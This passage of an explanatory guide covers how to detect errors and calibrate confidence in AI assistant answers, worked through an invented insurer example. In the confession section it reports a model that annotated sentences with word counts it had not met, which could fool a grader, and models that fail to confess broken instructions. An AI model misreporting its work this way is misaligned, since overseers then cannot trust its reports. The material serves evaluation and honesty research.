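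The insurer could therefore use self-review to check whether 14 March falls within 30 days of 20 February. Self-review is much less likely to reveal that the £250 excess is out of date, because a model that has only the 2025 booklet has no newer figure to compare it with.

Models also overlook errors in their own text that they would correct in someone else's. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, placed the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own partly written reply. Tsui measures the difference as

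blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's text) / (accuracy with the error in the user's text)

A model that corrects 80% of errors in the user's message but only 28% of the same errors in its own reply has a blind spot of 65%, the relative drop between the two rates. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models that do not reason before answering, and was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the open models' blind spot by 89%, so they often had the knowledge to correct their errors.

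This suggests that a service should start a new conversation for the review and present the draft as someone else's text. But the benefit may be small. Tsui took errors that models had made naturally and failed to correct, and showed them to the same models as a user's errors. The models caught only 4% to 11% of them. Tsui had chosen many of the planted errors so that the models could recognise them, which a service can't do with real mistakes.

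#### Chain-of-verification

In 2023 Dhuliawala and colleagues introduced chain-of-verification, which replaces the open-ended critique with specific questions. It has four steps:

1. The model drafts an answer: "The excess is £250, and you must report the damage within 30 days."
2. It writes questions that test the facts: "What excess applies to a burst pipe?" and "How soon must a customer report damage?"
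3. It answers each question separately, preferably without seeing the draft, so that it can't simply copy the error.
4. It compares these answers with the draft and writes a final version.

Short questions can reveal a mistake in a long answer. But if the same model answers them from the same old booklet, it will probably reply "£250" again. The method is more useful if the model searches for new evidence in the third step, though the result then depends on how good that search is.

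#### Training a model to report its own failures

Another approach is to train the model to report when its answer falls short. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (December 2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking that writes a "confession" after its answer. The confession lists the instructions that the answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. Training rewards the confession only for honesty, and admitting a failure does not reduce the reward for the main answer.

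In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternate between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" and "(18)" after its sentences without getting the lengths right, which might have fooled a careless grader. The model then wrote in its confession that it had not met the requirement.

OpenAI reports an average false-negative rate of 4.4% over tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, where a false negative is a case in which the model breaks an instruction and does not confess. As worded, the 4.4% is a share of all cases, not of failures. The model therefore failed to confess about 9% of its failures if it failed in half of the cases, but about 44% if it failed in a tenth of them. A buyer would need to know the failure rate to work out what share of failures the model confesses.

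According to OpenAI, almost all the missed failures came from confusion, including cases where the model failed to detect its own mistake. The insurer's assistant could confess to ignoring an instruction to read every retrieved passage, but it probably would not confess to giving the wrong excess, because it treated the outdated figure as correct. OpenAI describes the work as a proof of concept and had not yet done the training at large scale.

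### A second model checks the answer

A second model can read the question, the documents and the draft, then judge the draft. Alternatively, it can answer the question without seeing the draft, and software then compares the two answers. A judge can spot a missing condition in an otherwise accurate draft, but a fluent draft may mislead it. An independent answer avoids that influence but may differ from the draft for harmless reasons, such as the amount of detail.

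A model from a different family (a group of related models, usually from one company) often checks an answer better than the model that wrote it. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that models tended to favour solutions that resembled their own reasoning. As models became stronger, they became less effective at checking themselves and more effective at checking models from other families.

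#### Measuring disagreement between models

Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, turned independent answers into a confidence signal. The team, led from MIT, wanted to catch errors that a model repeats every time. Their method samples several answers from the model under test and from other models. It measures the model's own variation much as the pairwise uncertainty score does, then makes the same comparison across models:

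total uncertainty = 1 − average similarity between its answers and the other models' answers

The difference between the total uncertainty and the assistant's own variation is the extra disagreement between models. Suppose the assistant and a second model always answer "£250", while a third always answers "£400". If matching amounts have a similarity of 1 and different amounts have a similarity of 0, the assistant's own variation is 0 but the total uncertainty is 0.5.

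Hamidieh and colleagues tested five small open models on ten tasks. They compared two answers from each model with ten answers from a single model, so the improvement did not come from drawing more answers. Total uncertainty had a higher average AUROC on every task, with gains of 0.15 on HotpotQA and 0.14 on CoQA. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it rose from 0.53 to 0.58, which is still close to chance.

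The method works best when a question has one right answer that most models can give. It helps less with summaries, because two good summaries can look very different. It also depends on the models making different mistakes. Hamidieh and colleagues warn that models trained on similar data may disagree too little. A shared document can have the same effect. If the insurer gives all three models the 2025 booklet, all three may answer "£250".

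### How often two checks miss the same error

Suppose the insurer adds a second check that also misses 30% of wrong answers, and withholds an answer if either check flags it. If the checks fail independently, 9% of wrong answers (0.3 × 0.3) get past both. If they miss the same answers, 30% still get past both.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for the cases in between. If the checks miss shares m₁ and m₂ of the wrong answers, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, then

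share missed by both = m₁m₂ + ρ × √(m₁(1 − m₁)) × √(m₂(1 − m₂))

For the insurer's two checks this is 0.09 + 0.21ρ.

| Correlation between misses | Share of wrong answers missed by both | Released out of 100 wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 9 |
| 0.25 | 14% | about 14 |
| 1 | 30% | 30 |

The middle row uses the correlation that Gorbett and colleagues found between two open models' judgements of text. They tested 15 models on true and false claims, and on average both models in a pair accepted 13.3% of the false claims. Their experiment used fixed claims that neither model had written, so the correlation could be higher when one model judges another's writing.

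The second check also adds false alarms. If each check flags 10% of right answers, independently of the other, the insurer withholds 171 of its 900 right answers instead of 90. That may be worthwhile if the second check reduces the wrong answers released from 30 to 9, but probably not if it reduces them from 30 to 25.

#### Different companies, similar mistakes

A second model from another company won't necessarily make different errors from the first. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on a leaderboard of multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. In a smaller test, Ding found that GPT models and two of the three Claude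 models chose the same wrong answers more often than they would by chance.

Gorbett and colleagues measured how much it helps to check claims with two models from different families rather than the same family. They used probes on the models' internal activations to judge the claims. With one type of probe, both models accepted 9.8% of false claims in same-family pairs and 8.9% in different-family pairs. With another type, the rate was lower for same-family pairs, at 8.4% compared with 8.9%. Individual pairs varied far more, from 0.5% to 29%.

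These results suggest that a checker's own accuracy matters at least as much as who made it, which is consistent with the finding that a model from another family often checks answers better than the model that wrote them. The insurer can test candidate checkers on the 55 wrong answers its staff have already marked. If two checks each miss 17 of them, they would share about five misses if their errors were independent. If the insurer finds 12 shared misses, it should try a different second check.

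Gorbett and colleagues also describe a test that needs no marked answers. The tester gives both models a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them. If both models accept both statements in 6 of 100 such pairs, they share at least 6 errors. The true number may be higher, because the test only detects contradictions, and a model that accepts the false statement and rejects the true one does not contradict itself.

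#### Why more judges add little

A vendor might use a whole panel of models and release an answer only if most of them approve. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 pairs of sentences. The models had to decide whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The effective number of independent votes is

k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

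where k is the number of judges and φ the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, the result is 2.2.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, while equally accurate independent judges would almost always have been right in such cases. The panel was only 0.2 percentage points more accurate than its best member, and on two other datasets it was less accurate. Some of the shared errors may be matters of opinion, since the reference answer was the majority view of 100 people and Kohli deliberately included pairs on which those people disagreed.

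*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) reports that 67 models from 21 providers all got the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems wrong (5.2%). No system that selects one of the models' answers could have solved those problems. Calculations based on the errors of pairs of models predicted that all the models would fail on only 2.3% of problems, so testing two models at a time can understate how often a large group fails together. The 5.2% is imprecise because it is based on only 17 shared failures, and a wrong reference answer could also make every model appear to fail.

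### Testing an answer against its documents

A groundedness detector is a classifier that estimates whether the retrieved passages support the draft. Many detectors split the draft into sentences or claims, then look for a passage that entails each one. The sentence-scoring methods make a similar comparison with resampled answers.

Amazon, Google Cloud and Microsoft all sell detectors of this kind. In 2025 their outputs differed:

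- Amazon Bedrock's contextual grounding check returned one score for support from the source and another for relevance to the question. The customer could set a threshold for each.
- Google Cloud's check grounding service returned a support score from 0 to 1 and cited the passages that supported each claim.
- Azure's groundedness detection returned a yes-or-no result and marked the unsupported text.

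A support score measures how well the documents support an answer, not the probability that the answer is right. Google's score, for example, roughly represented the share of claims with support, so an answer with four supported claims and one invented deadline could score about 0.8. The score also does not show whether the documents are current. If the search step found nothing relevant, the detector may flag a correct answer, but the insurer can at least learn from the flag that a document is missing.

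Before buying the detector, the insurer can run a simple test by changing one amount, date or condition in each of 100 correct answers and counting how many of the altered answers the detector flags. It also runs the detector on the original answers to count false alarms. Planted errors may be easier to catch than natural ones, so a poor result is more informative than a good one.

### Testing an answer against formal rules

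Some parts of an insurance policy are precise enough for software to check by logic. Amazon Bedrock offers this as Automated Reasoning checks. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* describes the process:

1. The customer uploads a document that contains rules. The service extracts variables and if-then rules from it, and scores how fully and accurately they represent the document.
2. When the assistant drafts an answer, several language models separately translate the question and the draft into values for those variables.
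3. A solver, which is a program that works out whether logical statements can all be true together, compares the translation with the rules.

The third step is mathematically sound, but the first two can introduce mistakes because they translate language into logic. The insurer's staff therefore need to check the extracted rules.

Suppose there are two approved rules: the policy covers a burst pipe if the house has been empty for 30 days or less, and does not cover it if the house has been empty longer. The assistant tells a customer, "Yes, you are covered."

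| What the customer wrote | Result | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| The house was empty for 10 days | Valid | The rules prove the answer |
| The house was empty for six weeks | Invalid | The answer contradicts a rule |
| Nothing about whether it was empty | Satisfiable | The answer may be true or false, depending on a missing fact |
| It was empty for six weeks and occupied throughout | Impossible | The customer's statements conflict |
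| It was empty "for a while" | Translation ambiguous | The translating models disagree about the meaning |

The service returns two other results, one when the text is too complex and one when it cannot translate some of the text. The satisfiable result is especially useful because it comes with one scenario in which the answer is true and another in which it is false. The assistant can use these scenarios to ask how long the house was empty.

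The service also returns a confidence score, which measures only how many of the translating models produced the same interpretation of the text. A score of 1.0 means that they all did, but they could all have made the same mistake. The score also doesn't show whether the rules are current.

A valid result covers only the parts of the answer that the rules have variables for. In AWS's example, a student uses a fake doctor's note to claim the right to submit homework late. The claim may pass if no variable records whether the note is genuine. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* lists further limits. The service supports only US English and checks only complete responses, so it can't check an answer as it appears to the customer. It also returns findings without blocking anything, so the insurer's own software must act on an invalid result.

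This check can catch an error in the burst-pipe excess that a groundedness detector would miss. A rule that sets the excess at £400 from January 2026 would mark "£250" as invalid even if the search step found only the old booklet. But staff must update the rule whenever the excess changes, or the software will reject correct answers.

AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) advertises "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses". AWS does not name the test in the announcement, and "up to" suggests the best result rather than a typical one. If the figure is the share of correct answers that the check approves, a check that approved every answer, right or wrong, would score 100%. To learn how many errors would reach customers, the insurer should run its 55 known wrong answers through the service and count how many are marked valid.

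## Testing whether a score can be trusted

The insurer's figures so far rest on 200 answers that its staff marked by hand. (All figures for the insurer are invented.) That is a small sample, and the staff can make mistakes too. A buyer who wants to rely on a score should test it in this order:

1. Draw questions from real use.
2. Write the marking rules before anyone sees the answers.
3. Label each answer right or wrong.
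4. Compute accuracy, AUROC, ECE and the Brier score.
5. Work out an error margin for each figure.
6. Recalibrate the scores.
7. Test the new scores on fresh questions.

### Drawing the questions and writing the rules

The insurer draws its questions at random from last month's log, because questions that staff make up would probably be tidier than the ones customers ask. It can draw extra questions on a rare subject such as subsidence, but each must then count for less in the overall accuracy.

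Weights can also save marking time. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026) started with 998 answers that several automatic graders had scored. They labelled all 167 answers on which their own grader disagreed with any of three others, plus a random 233 of the remaining 831. They counted each of the 233 as about 3.6 answers, so that together they represented all 831.

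Husain and Saha recommend pass-or-fail labels over rating scales because such labels encourage clear criteria. The labelling rules should also cover awkward cases in advance, such as an answer that gives the correct amount but cites the wrong clause, or one where the assistant declines to answer. For example, Feng and colleagues found no clear difference between two sets of confidence scores on 144 answers, but one set was clearly worse when they also counted 32 declined answers as failures.

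Two people should mark each answer separately, without seeing its confidence score or a model's verdict. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) notes that its labelling form displayed the model's verdict, which biases people's labels towards that verdict. A third person should settle disagreements, which will arise even on plain facts. Feng and colleagues' two markers looked everything up and still disagreed on 44 of 400 answers.

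### People and model judges

If two people each mark the same 200 answers at five minutes per answer, they need about 33 hours in total. A model judge, which is a language model instructed to mark answers, would cost about $2 for the 200 answers at the invented price of $0.009 per request.

Some recent model judges agree with people about as often as people agree with each other. In *SLR-Eval* (2026), a test of software specifications, a single model judgment matched a human reviewer on 89.9% of criteria, and two human reviewers matched each other on 89.6%. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with human annotators on 90% to 93% of answers from four leading models.

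Results were much worse in a setting closer to the insurer's. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) describes an assistant that answers students' questions about policies. On a scale from 0 to 2, GPT-5.4 rated the assistant's answers 1.44 on average for correctness, while human raters gave them 1.24. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), was only 0.14 for correctness and 0.40 for groundedness. GPT-5.4 had the same retrieved passages as the assistant, which help more in judging groundedness than correctness.

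Judges can also be too strict. On legal questions in *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a judge passed 62.1% of GPT-4o's answers, while human raters passed 72.0%. Nearly all the disagreements were answers that the judge had failed and the people had passed, often because the answer was accurate but not specific enough. (The raters were two of the paper's own authors, who had the official answers in front of them.)

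An incomplete answer key can make a judge too strict. Feng and colleagues looked at 26 answers that people considered factually correct but that did not match the key. Judges given only the key scored these answers about 0.3 out of 1 on average, while judges also given retrieved facts averaged 0.65 to 0.78. The insurer should therefore give its judge the policy wording in force as well as a list of expected answers.

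A judge's agreement with people is hard to interpret without knowing how well people agree with each other. In *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, He, Shan and colleagues (2026) re-examined three tests in which people had rated code summaries, descriptions of code changes, and the readability of code. They compared each person with the rest of the panel, whereas researchers usually just combine the ratings into one label and compare the judge with that. The best judges from the original studies scored below this human baseline overall, and three newer models, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, were not consistently better. These ratings are more subjective than the amount of an excess, so the insurer's judge may do better.

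Adding judges doesn't necessarily cancel out their errors, as the nine-judge panel in the previous section showed. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found the same problem with decision models. On health questions, three language models repeated Jev's wrong verdicts 56% of the time, compared with the 28% expected if their errors were independent.

### How judge errors bias the result

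Suppose the insurer runs a model judge on its 200 marked answers.

| | Answer is right | Answer is wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passes it | 131 | 11 | 142 |
| Judge fails it | 14 | 44 | 58 |
| Total | 145 | 55 | 200 |

The judge makes 25 mistakes, but its pass rate of 71% is close to the true accuracy of 72.5%, because the two kinds of mistake nearly cancel out. They would not cancel if the assistant's accuracy changed. Let θ be the true accuracy, q₁ the share of right answers that the judge passes (here 0.90) and q₀ the share of wrong answers that it fails (0.80). Then

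pass rate = θ × q₁ + (1 − θ) × (1 − q₀)

If the assistant became 95% accurate, the judge's score would be about 87%. If its accuracy fell to 50%, the score would be 55%. A judge like this underrates good assistants and overrates bad ones.

In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recommend solving the equation for the true accuracy:

θ = (pass rate + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

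Suppose the judge passes 82% of 2,000 new answers. With the unrounded error rates from the table, the corrected accuracy is 0.62/0.703, or 88%. The raw figure has a margin of less than two percentage points either way, but it is six points too low. The corrected figure has a margin of about seven points, because q₀ and q₁ come from only 55 wrong and 145 right answers.

If staff marked 200 of the new answers instead, the margin would be about 4.5 points, so the judge isn't worth using for a single month. Similarly, Lee and colleagues tested seven judges against people's votes on which of two chatbot replies was better, and none would have given a more precise result than using the same number of human labels directly. On an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini did give a more precise result. A judge may also be worth using if the insurer can use the same q₀ and q₁ for several months.

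But this correction works only if the judge's error rates stay the same, and they can differ between the models it marks. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two small open models on biology questions. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the judge, Mistral Large, could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones, and its raw marks put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates widened that gap to 33 points, with a 95% interval that excluded zero.

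Fiedler tests this with J, which is q₀ + q₁ − 1, the denominator of the correction formula. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. The insurer's judge has a J of 0.70, while Mistral Large had 0.09 on Gemma's biology answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. When J is close to zero, dividing by it turns a small error in q₀ or q₁ into a large error in the result. Too few labels can also produce impossible results. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, one of the judge's error rates was estimated from three labels, and three of the four corrected hallucination rates fell below zero.

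A safer formula starts with the tested model's accuracy on the hand-marked answers and adjusts it by part of the difference between the judge's pass rates on the new answers and on the marked ones. The adjustment is smaller when the judge is worse. In Fiedler's biology test, this method correctly put Gemma ahead but got the size of the gap wrong, at about 14 points, so it can't make up for a very poor judge either.

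#### Wrong labels can favour the wrong score

Label errors also distort tests of confidence scores. Feng and colleagues asked two models factual questions and had them state their confidence. They recalibrated the scores using exact matching, in which software marks an answer right only if it matches the answer key. With those labels, the scores they chose had a Brier score 0.239 better than that of the models' stated confidence, but with human labels on the same 141 answers, it was 0.103 worse.

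Exact matching had rejected 42% of the correct answers, which made the recalibrated scores too low. For example, suppose the model gave a correct answer a confidence of 1.00 and the recalibrated score was 0.72. If the answer is labelled correct, the squared errors are 0 for the model's confidence and 0.08 for the recalibrated score. If it is mislabelled as wrong, they are 1.00 and 0.52, so the lower score appears more accurate. If a service released only answers scored at least 0.8, the recalibrated scores would withhold 57 more correct answers per 100 and only 8 more wrong ones. The difference was much smaller when Feng and colleagues repeated the test on new questions.

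### Error margins

Ten of the 100 answers in the insurer's top group are wrong, but another 100 might contain six errors or fifteen. A 95% interval gives a plausible range for the underlying rate. If the insurer drew many samples and worked out an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. For n answers of which a share p are wrong, the Wilson interval is

[ p + z²/(2n) ± z × √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²) ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

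with z = 1.96. For 10 errors in 100 it runs from 5.5% to 17.4%.

| Score | Error rate the score implies | Observed errors | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 5% | 10 of 100 | 5.5% to 17.4% |
| 0.75 | 25% | 21 of 60 | 24% to 48% |
| 0.55 | 45% | 24 of 40 | 45% to 74% |
| All | 19% | 55 of 200 | 22% to 34% |

No single group gives strong evidence that its score is too high. Even in the top group, the 5% error rate implied by the score is only just outside the interval, and a more cautious formula gives an interval of 4.9% to 17.6%, which includes 5%. The evidence is clearer for all 200 answers together, where the scores imply a 19% error rate and the interval starts at 22%.

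AUROC and ECE need margins of error too. The usual method is the bootstrap, in which software draws 200 answers at random from the original 200, allowing repeats, and recomputes the measure. It does this a few thousand times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. The insurer's AUROC of 0.757 has a margin of about 0.07 either way, so 200 answers are too few to tell whether a method with an AUROC of 0.78 is better.

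#### What zero errors can show

Suppose a vendor checks n answers and finds no errors. If the true error rate is p and the answers are independent, the chance of this is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that remains plausible, at the usual 5% cut-off, is the one for which

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.00. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

After 200 answers without an error, the true error rate could still be as high as 1.5%, at 95% confidence. To show at the same confidence that errors occur in fewer than 1 in 100,000 answers, a vendor needs to check about 300,000 answers and find no errors. At five minutes each, that takes 25,000 hours, or roughly 15 years of work for one person. If the vendor finds one error in n answers, the upper limit on the error rate is about 4.7/n, so the vendor would need about 470,000 answers with only that one error.

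A model judge could read the answers first, with people checking only those it marks as wrong. But if the judge catches 80% of errors and none are found in n answers, the true error rate could plausibly still be as high as 3/(0.8n). The vendor would need 375,000 answers to lower that limit to 1 in 100,000. The 80% figure is also uncertain, especially for errors so rare that nobody has collected examples of them.

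#### Several questions about one document

These formulas assume that the answers are independent. Suppose the 100 answers in the top group concern only 20 booklets, with five questions about each. If one booklet is out of date, all five answers may be wrong for the same reason. The previous section's formula for the effective number of votes in a panel of judges applies here too. If the outcomes of two questions about the same booklet have a correlation of 0.3, five answers count as 5/(1 + 4 × 0.3), or about 2.3 independent ones. The 100 answers then count as about 45, and the interval widens from 5.5–17.4% to about 4–22%. The 3/n rule also assumes independence, so 300,000 answers about a few hundred documents would not support a rate of 1 in 100,000.

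The insurer can handle this in a bootstrap by drawing whole booklets instead of single answers. Fiedler gives the general rule of resampling whatever unit the test design sampled.

In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a report on the statistics of AI tests (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026). NIST's summary, *New Report*, distinguishes accuracy on the questions in a test from accuracy on the wider set of similar questions. Estimates for the wider set need a larger uncertainty interval, because a different choice of test questions would have given a different result. Two models can therefore differ clearly on the test questions without differing clearly on the wider set.

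The insurer wants to know about next month's customers, so it needs the wider interval. If it asks each of its 200 questions ten times, it has 2,000 answers but still only 200 questions. The repeats average out the randomness in the model's answers, which helps more on some tasks than on others. NIST compares two reasoning tasks on which a group of models averaged about 83%. On word problems about tables, the models were fairly consistent on each question but did much better on some questions than on others. On questions about logical validity, they varied more from one attempt to the next and less from question to question. Repeats are therefore more useful for the logic task, while new questions are more useful for the table problems.

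Keller and colleagues also recommend a statistical model that estimates the difficulty of each question. It gave narrower intervals in tests of 22 language models, but it relies on more assumptions about the data. NIST has drafted broader advice in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* and took comments on the draft until 31 March 2026.

### How the choice of groups changes ECE

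Computing ECE requires dividing the answers into groups, and the choice of groups can change the result. Suppose 80 of 100 answers scored 0.90 are right, and 70 of 100 answers scored 0.60 are right. If each score has its own group, the gap between score and accuracy is 0.10 in both, so ECE is 0.10. If all 200 answers are in one group, the average score is 0.75 and the accuracy is 75%, so ECE is zero even though both scores were off by 0.10, because the two gaps cancel out.

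Very small groups have the opposite effect and inflate the ECE. Suppose the insurer had perfectly calibrated scores of 0.90, 0.65 and 0.40. On 200 new answers in groups of 100, 60 and 40, chance alone would produce an average ECE of about 0.04. If the insurer split each group into batches of ten, the average would rise to about 0.10. A vendor's ECE of 0.05 may therefore mean very little unless the vendor also reports the number of answers and how they were grouped. A table of scores, counts and accuracies, like the insurer's, is more informative than the ECE alone.

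### Recalibrating with one parameter

If the scores are too high throughout, one fitted number can remove much of the error. The method, temperature scaling, converts each score p into

p′ = p^(1/T) / ( p^(1/T) + (1 − p)^(1/T) )

A T above 1 moves every score towards 0.5, and a T below 1 moves scores away from it. The calculation is similar to the temperature setting on a model's output, but the insurer applies it to finished scores, so it works even when the vendor has fixed that setting. Software tries different values of T on the marked answers and keeps the one that makes the observed results most probable.

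For the insurer's 200 answers, the best T is about 1.4.

| Original score | After one parameter | After two parameters | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| ECE | 0.043 | 0.013 | |

Fitting one parameter, T, cuts the ECE from 0.085 to 0.043. It can do little to correct the bottom group, because no value of T moves a score across 0.5. Adding a second parameter, which shifts all the scores up or down, removes most of the remaining calibration error. Neither parameter changes the order of the scores, so AUROC stays at 0.757.

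These results overstate how well the method works, because the insurer computed them from the same answers it used to choose the parameters. It should mark a new sample of answers and recompute the measures on that. If it can't mark more answers, it can split the 200 it has into five parts, fit the parameters on four and test them on the fifth, then repeat this until it has tested on every part. It should keep answers about the same booklet in the same part.

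### What happened when outsiders tested Jev

Islam, a data engineer at the consultancy Verne, applied these steps to Jev on 30 September 2026. Jev is a decision model whose maker promises calibrated probabilities. In Verne's test, Jev had to sort 1,232 messages from a public, labelled set of banking questions into 77 categories.

Jev's average confidence was 88.1%, but it was right only 79.5% of the time, and its ECE was 0.086. It gave a confidence of 1.0 to 41% of the messages, and 97.5% of those answers were right, compared with 44% for scores between 0.6 and 0.7. Roughly 13 of the 505 full-confidence answers were wrong, so the plausible error rate at that score is about 1.5% to 4.4%.

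Islam then fitted one temperature on 50 labelled messages and tested it on others, repeating this with 50 different random splits. The median ECE fell by about a third, from 0.092 to 0.059. With 400 labels it fell to 0.058, so the extra 350 labels made almost no difference. Adjusting a single parameter probably couldn't reduce the ECE much further, and some of what remained may be due to chance. For 6.2% of the messages, Jev gave the correct category a probability of exactly zero, which changing the temperature cannot raise.

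The direction of the error depends on the task. Islam cites an audit on Texas police reports of road crashes in which Jev's probabilities were not extreme enough, and recalibration cut the error to less than a third. Lin (2026), in *Beyond Ranking*, found that Jev was very overconfident when judging whether a text was relevant to a search. Only 66% of the query-text pairs it scored above 0.9 were relevant. A two-parameter correction fitted on 2,257 labelled pairs removed much of the error and also worked on a second test collection. A correction can therefore work on similar questions, though one fitted on search results or police reports may not suit the insurer's questions.

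Islam also points out that TypeSafe, in its launch post, names the predictions of larger models as its reference for calibration. Jev could match those models closely and still be wrong wherever they are wrong.

### Measuring self-knowledge by signal detection

AUROC can mislead a buyer comparing two models, because it depends partly on how well each model does the task. A model that is better at the task has more evidence to base its confidence on. In *Measuring the metacognition of AI*, Servajean and Servajean (2026) propose using a measure from psychology that accounts for task performance.

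The measure comes from signal detection theory, which describes how well someone distinguishes two kinds of thing. The insurer's model judge passes 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. The function z converts each share into a position on the standard normal curve, and the distance between the two positions is the judge's sensitivity:

d′ = z(0.90) − z(0.20) = 1.28 + 0.84 = 2.12

If the judge also rates its confidence in each verdict, software can work out meta-d′, the d′ that an ideal judge would need to produce those ratings. Dividing meta-d′ by d′ gives the M-ratio, which shows how much of the available information the confidence ratings use. A ratio of 1 is ideal. If meta-d′ were 1.70, the M-ratio would be 0.80.

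Servajean and Servajean tested GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 on three two-choice tasks. The models judged whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether someone had deleted the word "the" from it. After each choice they rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The M-ratios ranged from about 0.65 to 0.90, so the ratings were informative, but less informative than ideal.

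The missing-word task shows why the ratio is useful. GPT-5's d′ was more than twice that of either other model, so its confidence would probably also separate right from wrong answers better by AUROC. But the differences in M-ratio were too uncertain to show that GPT-5 was any better at judging its own answers once its higher d′ was taken into account. In a second experiment, Servajean and Servajean told the models that one of the two answers carried a high risk if wrong. GPT-5 became less likely to give the risky answer in all three tasks, and the other models did in most cases.

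The method relies on assumptions about how confidence arises, and it does not measure calibration. The experiments used simple two-choice tasks and did not cover hallucinations. The insurer could still use the M-ratio to compare judges that answer yes or no, but for the assistant's written answers it would have to use AUROC and compare models on the same questions.

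## Choosing a threshold and handling doubtful answers

Once the insurer knows how far it can trust its scores, it can choose a threshold for releasing answers. A higher threshold lets fewer errors through but leaves more customers waiting. How high to set it depends mainly on what a wrong answer costs. (All figures for the insurer are invented.)

### The break-even rule

Suppose a right answer gains 1 unit, a wrong answer loses c units, and passing the question on costs nothing. If an answer is right with probability p, releasing it gains on average

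p − c(1 − p)

which is above zero when

p > c / (1 + c)

*Answer or Abstain* (Jiang, 2026) traces this way of assigning penalties to errors and abstentions to work by Chow in 1970. Some benchmarks that deduct points for wrong answers use the same arithmetic.

If a right answer saves the insurer a £4 phone call and a wrong one costs £10 on average in complaints and corrections, c is 10/4 = 2.5 and the threshold is 2.5/3.5 = 0.714. The insurer can use a different c for each topic. A wrong closing time for the claims line might cost a quarter of what a right answer saves, so the assistant should give any answer that is more than 20% likely to be right. If a wrong statement about cover costs 19 times what a right one saves, the threshold is 0.95. On a yes-or-no question with c below 1, the assistant should always give the more likely answer, because the threshold is below 50% and that answer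 is at least 50% likely to be right.

With c = 2.5, the rule releases the answers scored 0.95 and 0.75 and withholds those scored 0.55.

| Score | Answers | Right | Wrong | Gain the score predicts | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 100 | 90 | 10 | 82.5 | 65 |
| 0.75 | 60 | 39 | 21 | 7.5 | −13.5 |
| 0.55 | 40 | 16 | 24 | −23 | −44 |

The score predicts that 45 of the 60 answers in the middle group are right, for a gain of 45 − 15 × 2.5 = 7.5. Only 39 are right, so releasing them loses 13.5. Recalibration would have prevented this by moving the group's score below the break-even point of 0.714. But with only 60 answers, the 95% interval for the error rate runs from 24% to 48%. This includes the break-even error rate of 28.6%, so the loss could be bad luck.

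The rule uses a probability, but some products also return a second number that looks like one. Snowflake's *Cortex AI Functions*, the documentation for a data company's decision model, gives an example in which the model classifies a document as an invoice with a probability of 0.996 and a "confidence" of 0.976. It warns that the two are not interchangeable. The example's figures match a formula that divides the entropy of the three options' probabilities by the largest possible entropy and subtracts the result from one. If that is the formula, a yes-or-no answer with a probability of 0.90 has a confidence of only 0.53. An insurer that applied its 0.714 threshold to the confidence value would then be requiring a probability of 0.95 for yes-or-no answers.

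### What each threshold gives up

Coverage is the share of questions that the system answers without passing them on. (Statisticians who work on prediction sets use the word for something else, the share of sets that contain the right answer.)

| Answers released | Coverage | Wrong among those released | Total gain at c = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 27.5% | 7.5 |
| Scored 0.75 or higher | 80% | 19.4% | 51.5 |
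| Scored 0.95 | 50% | 10% | 65 |

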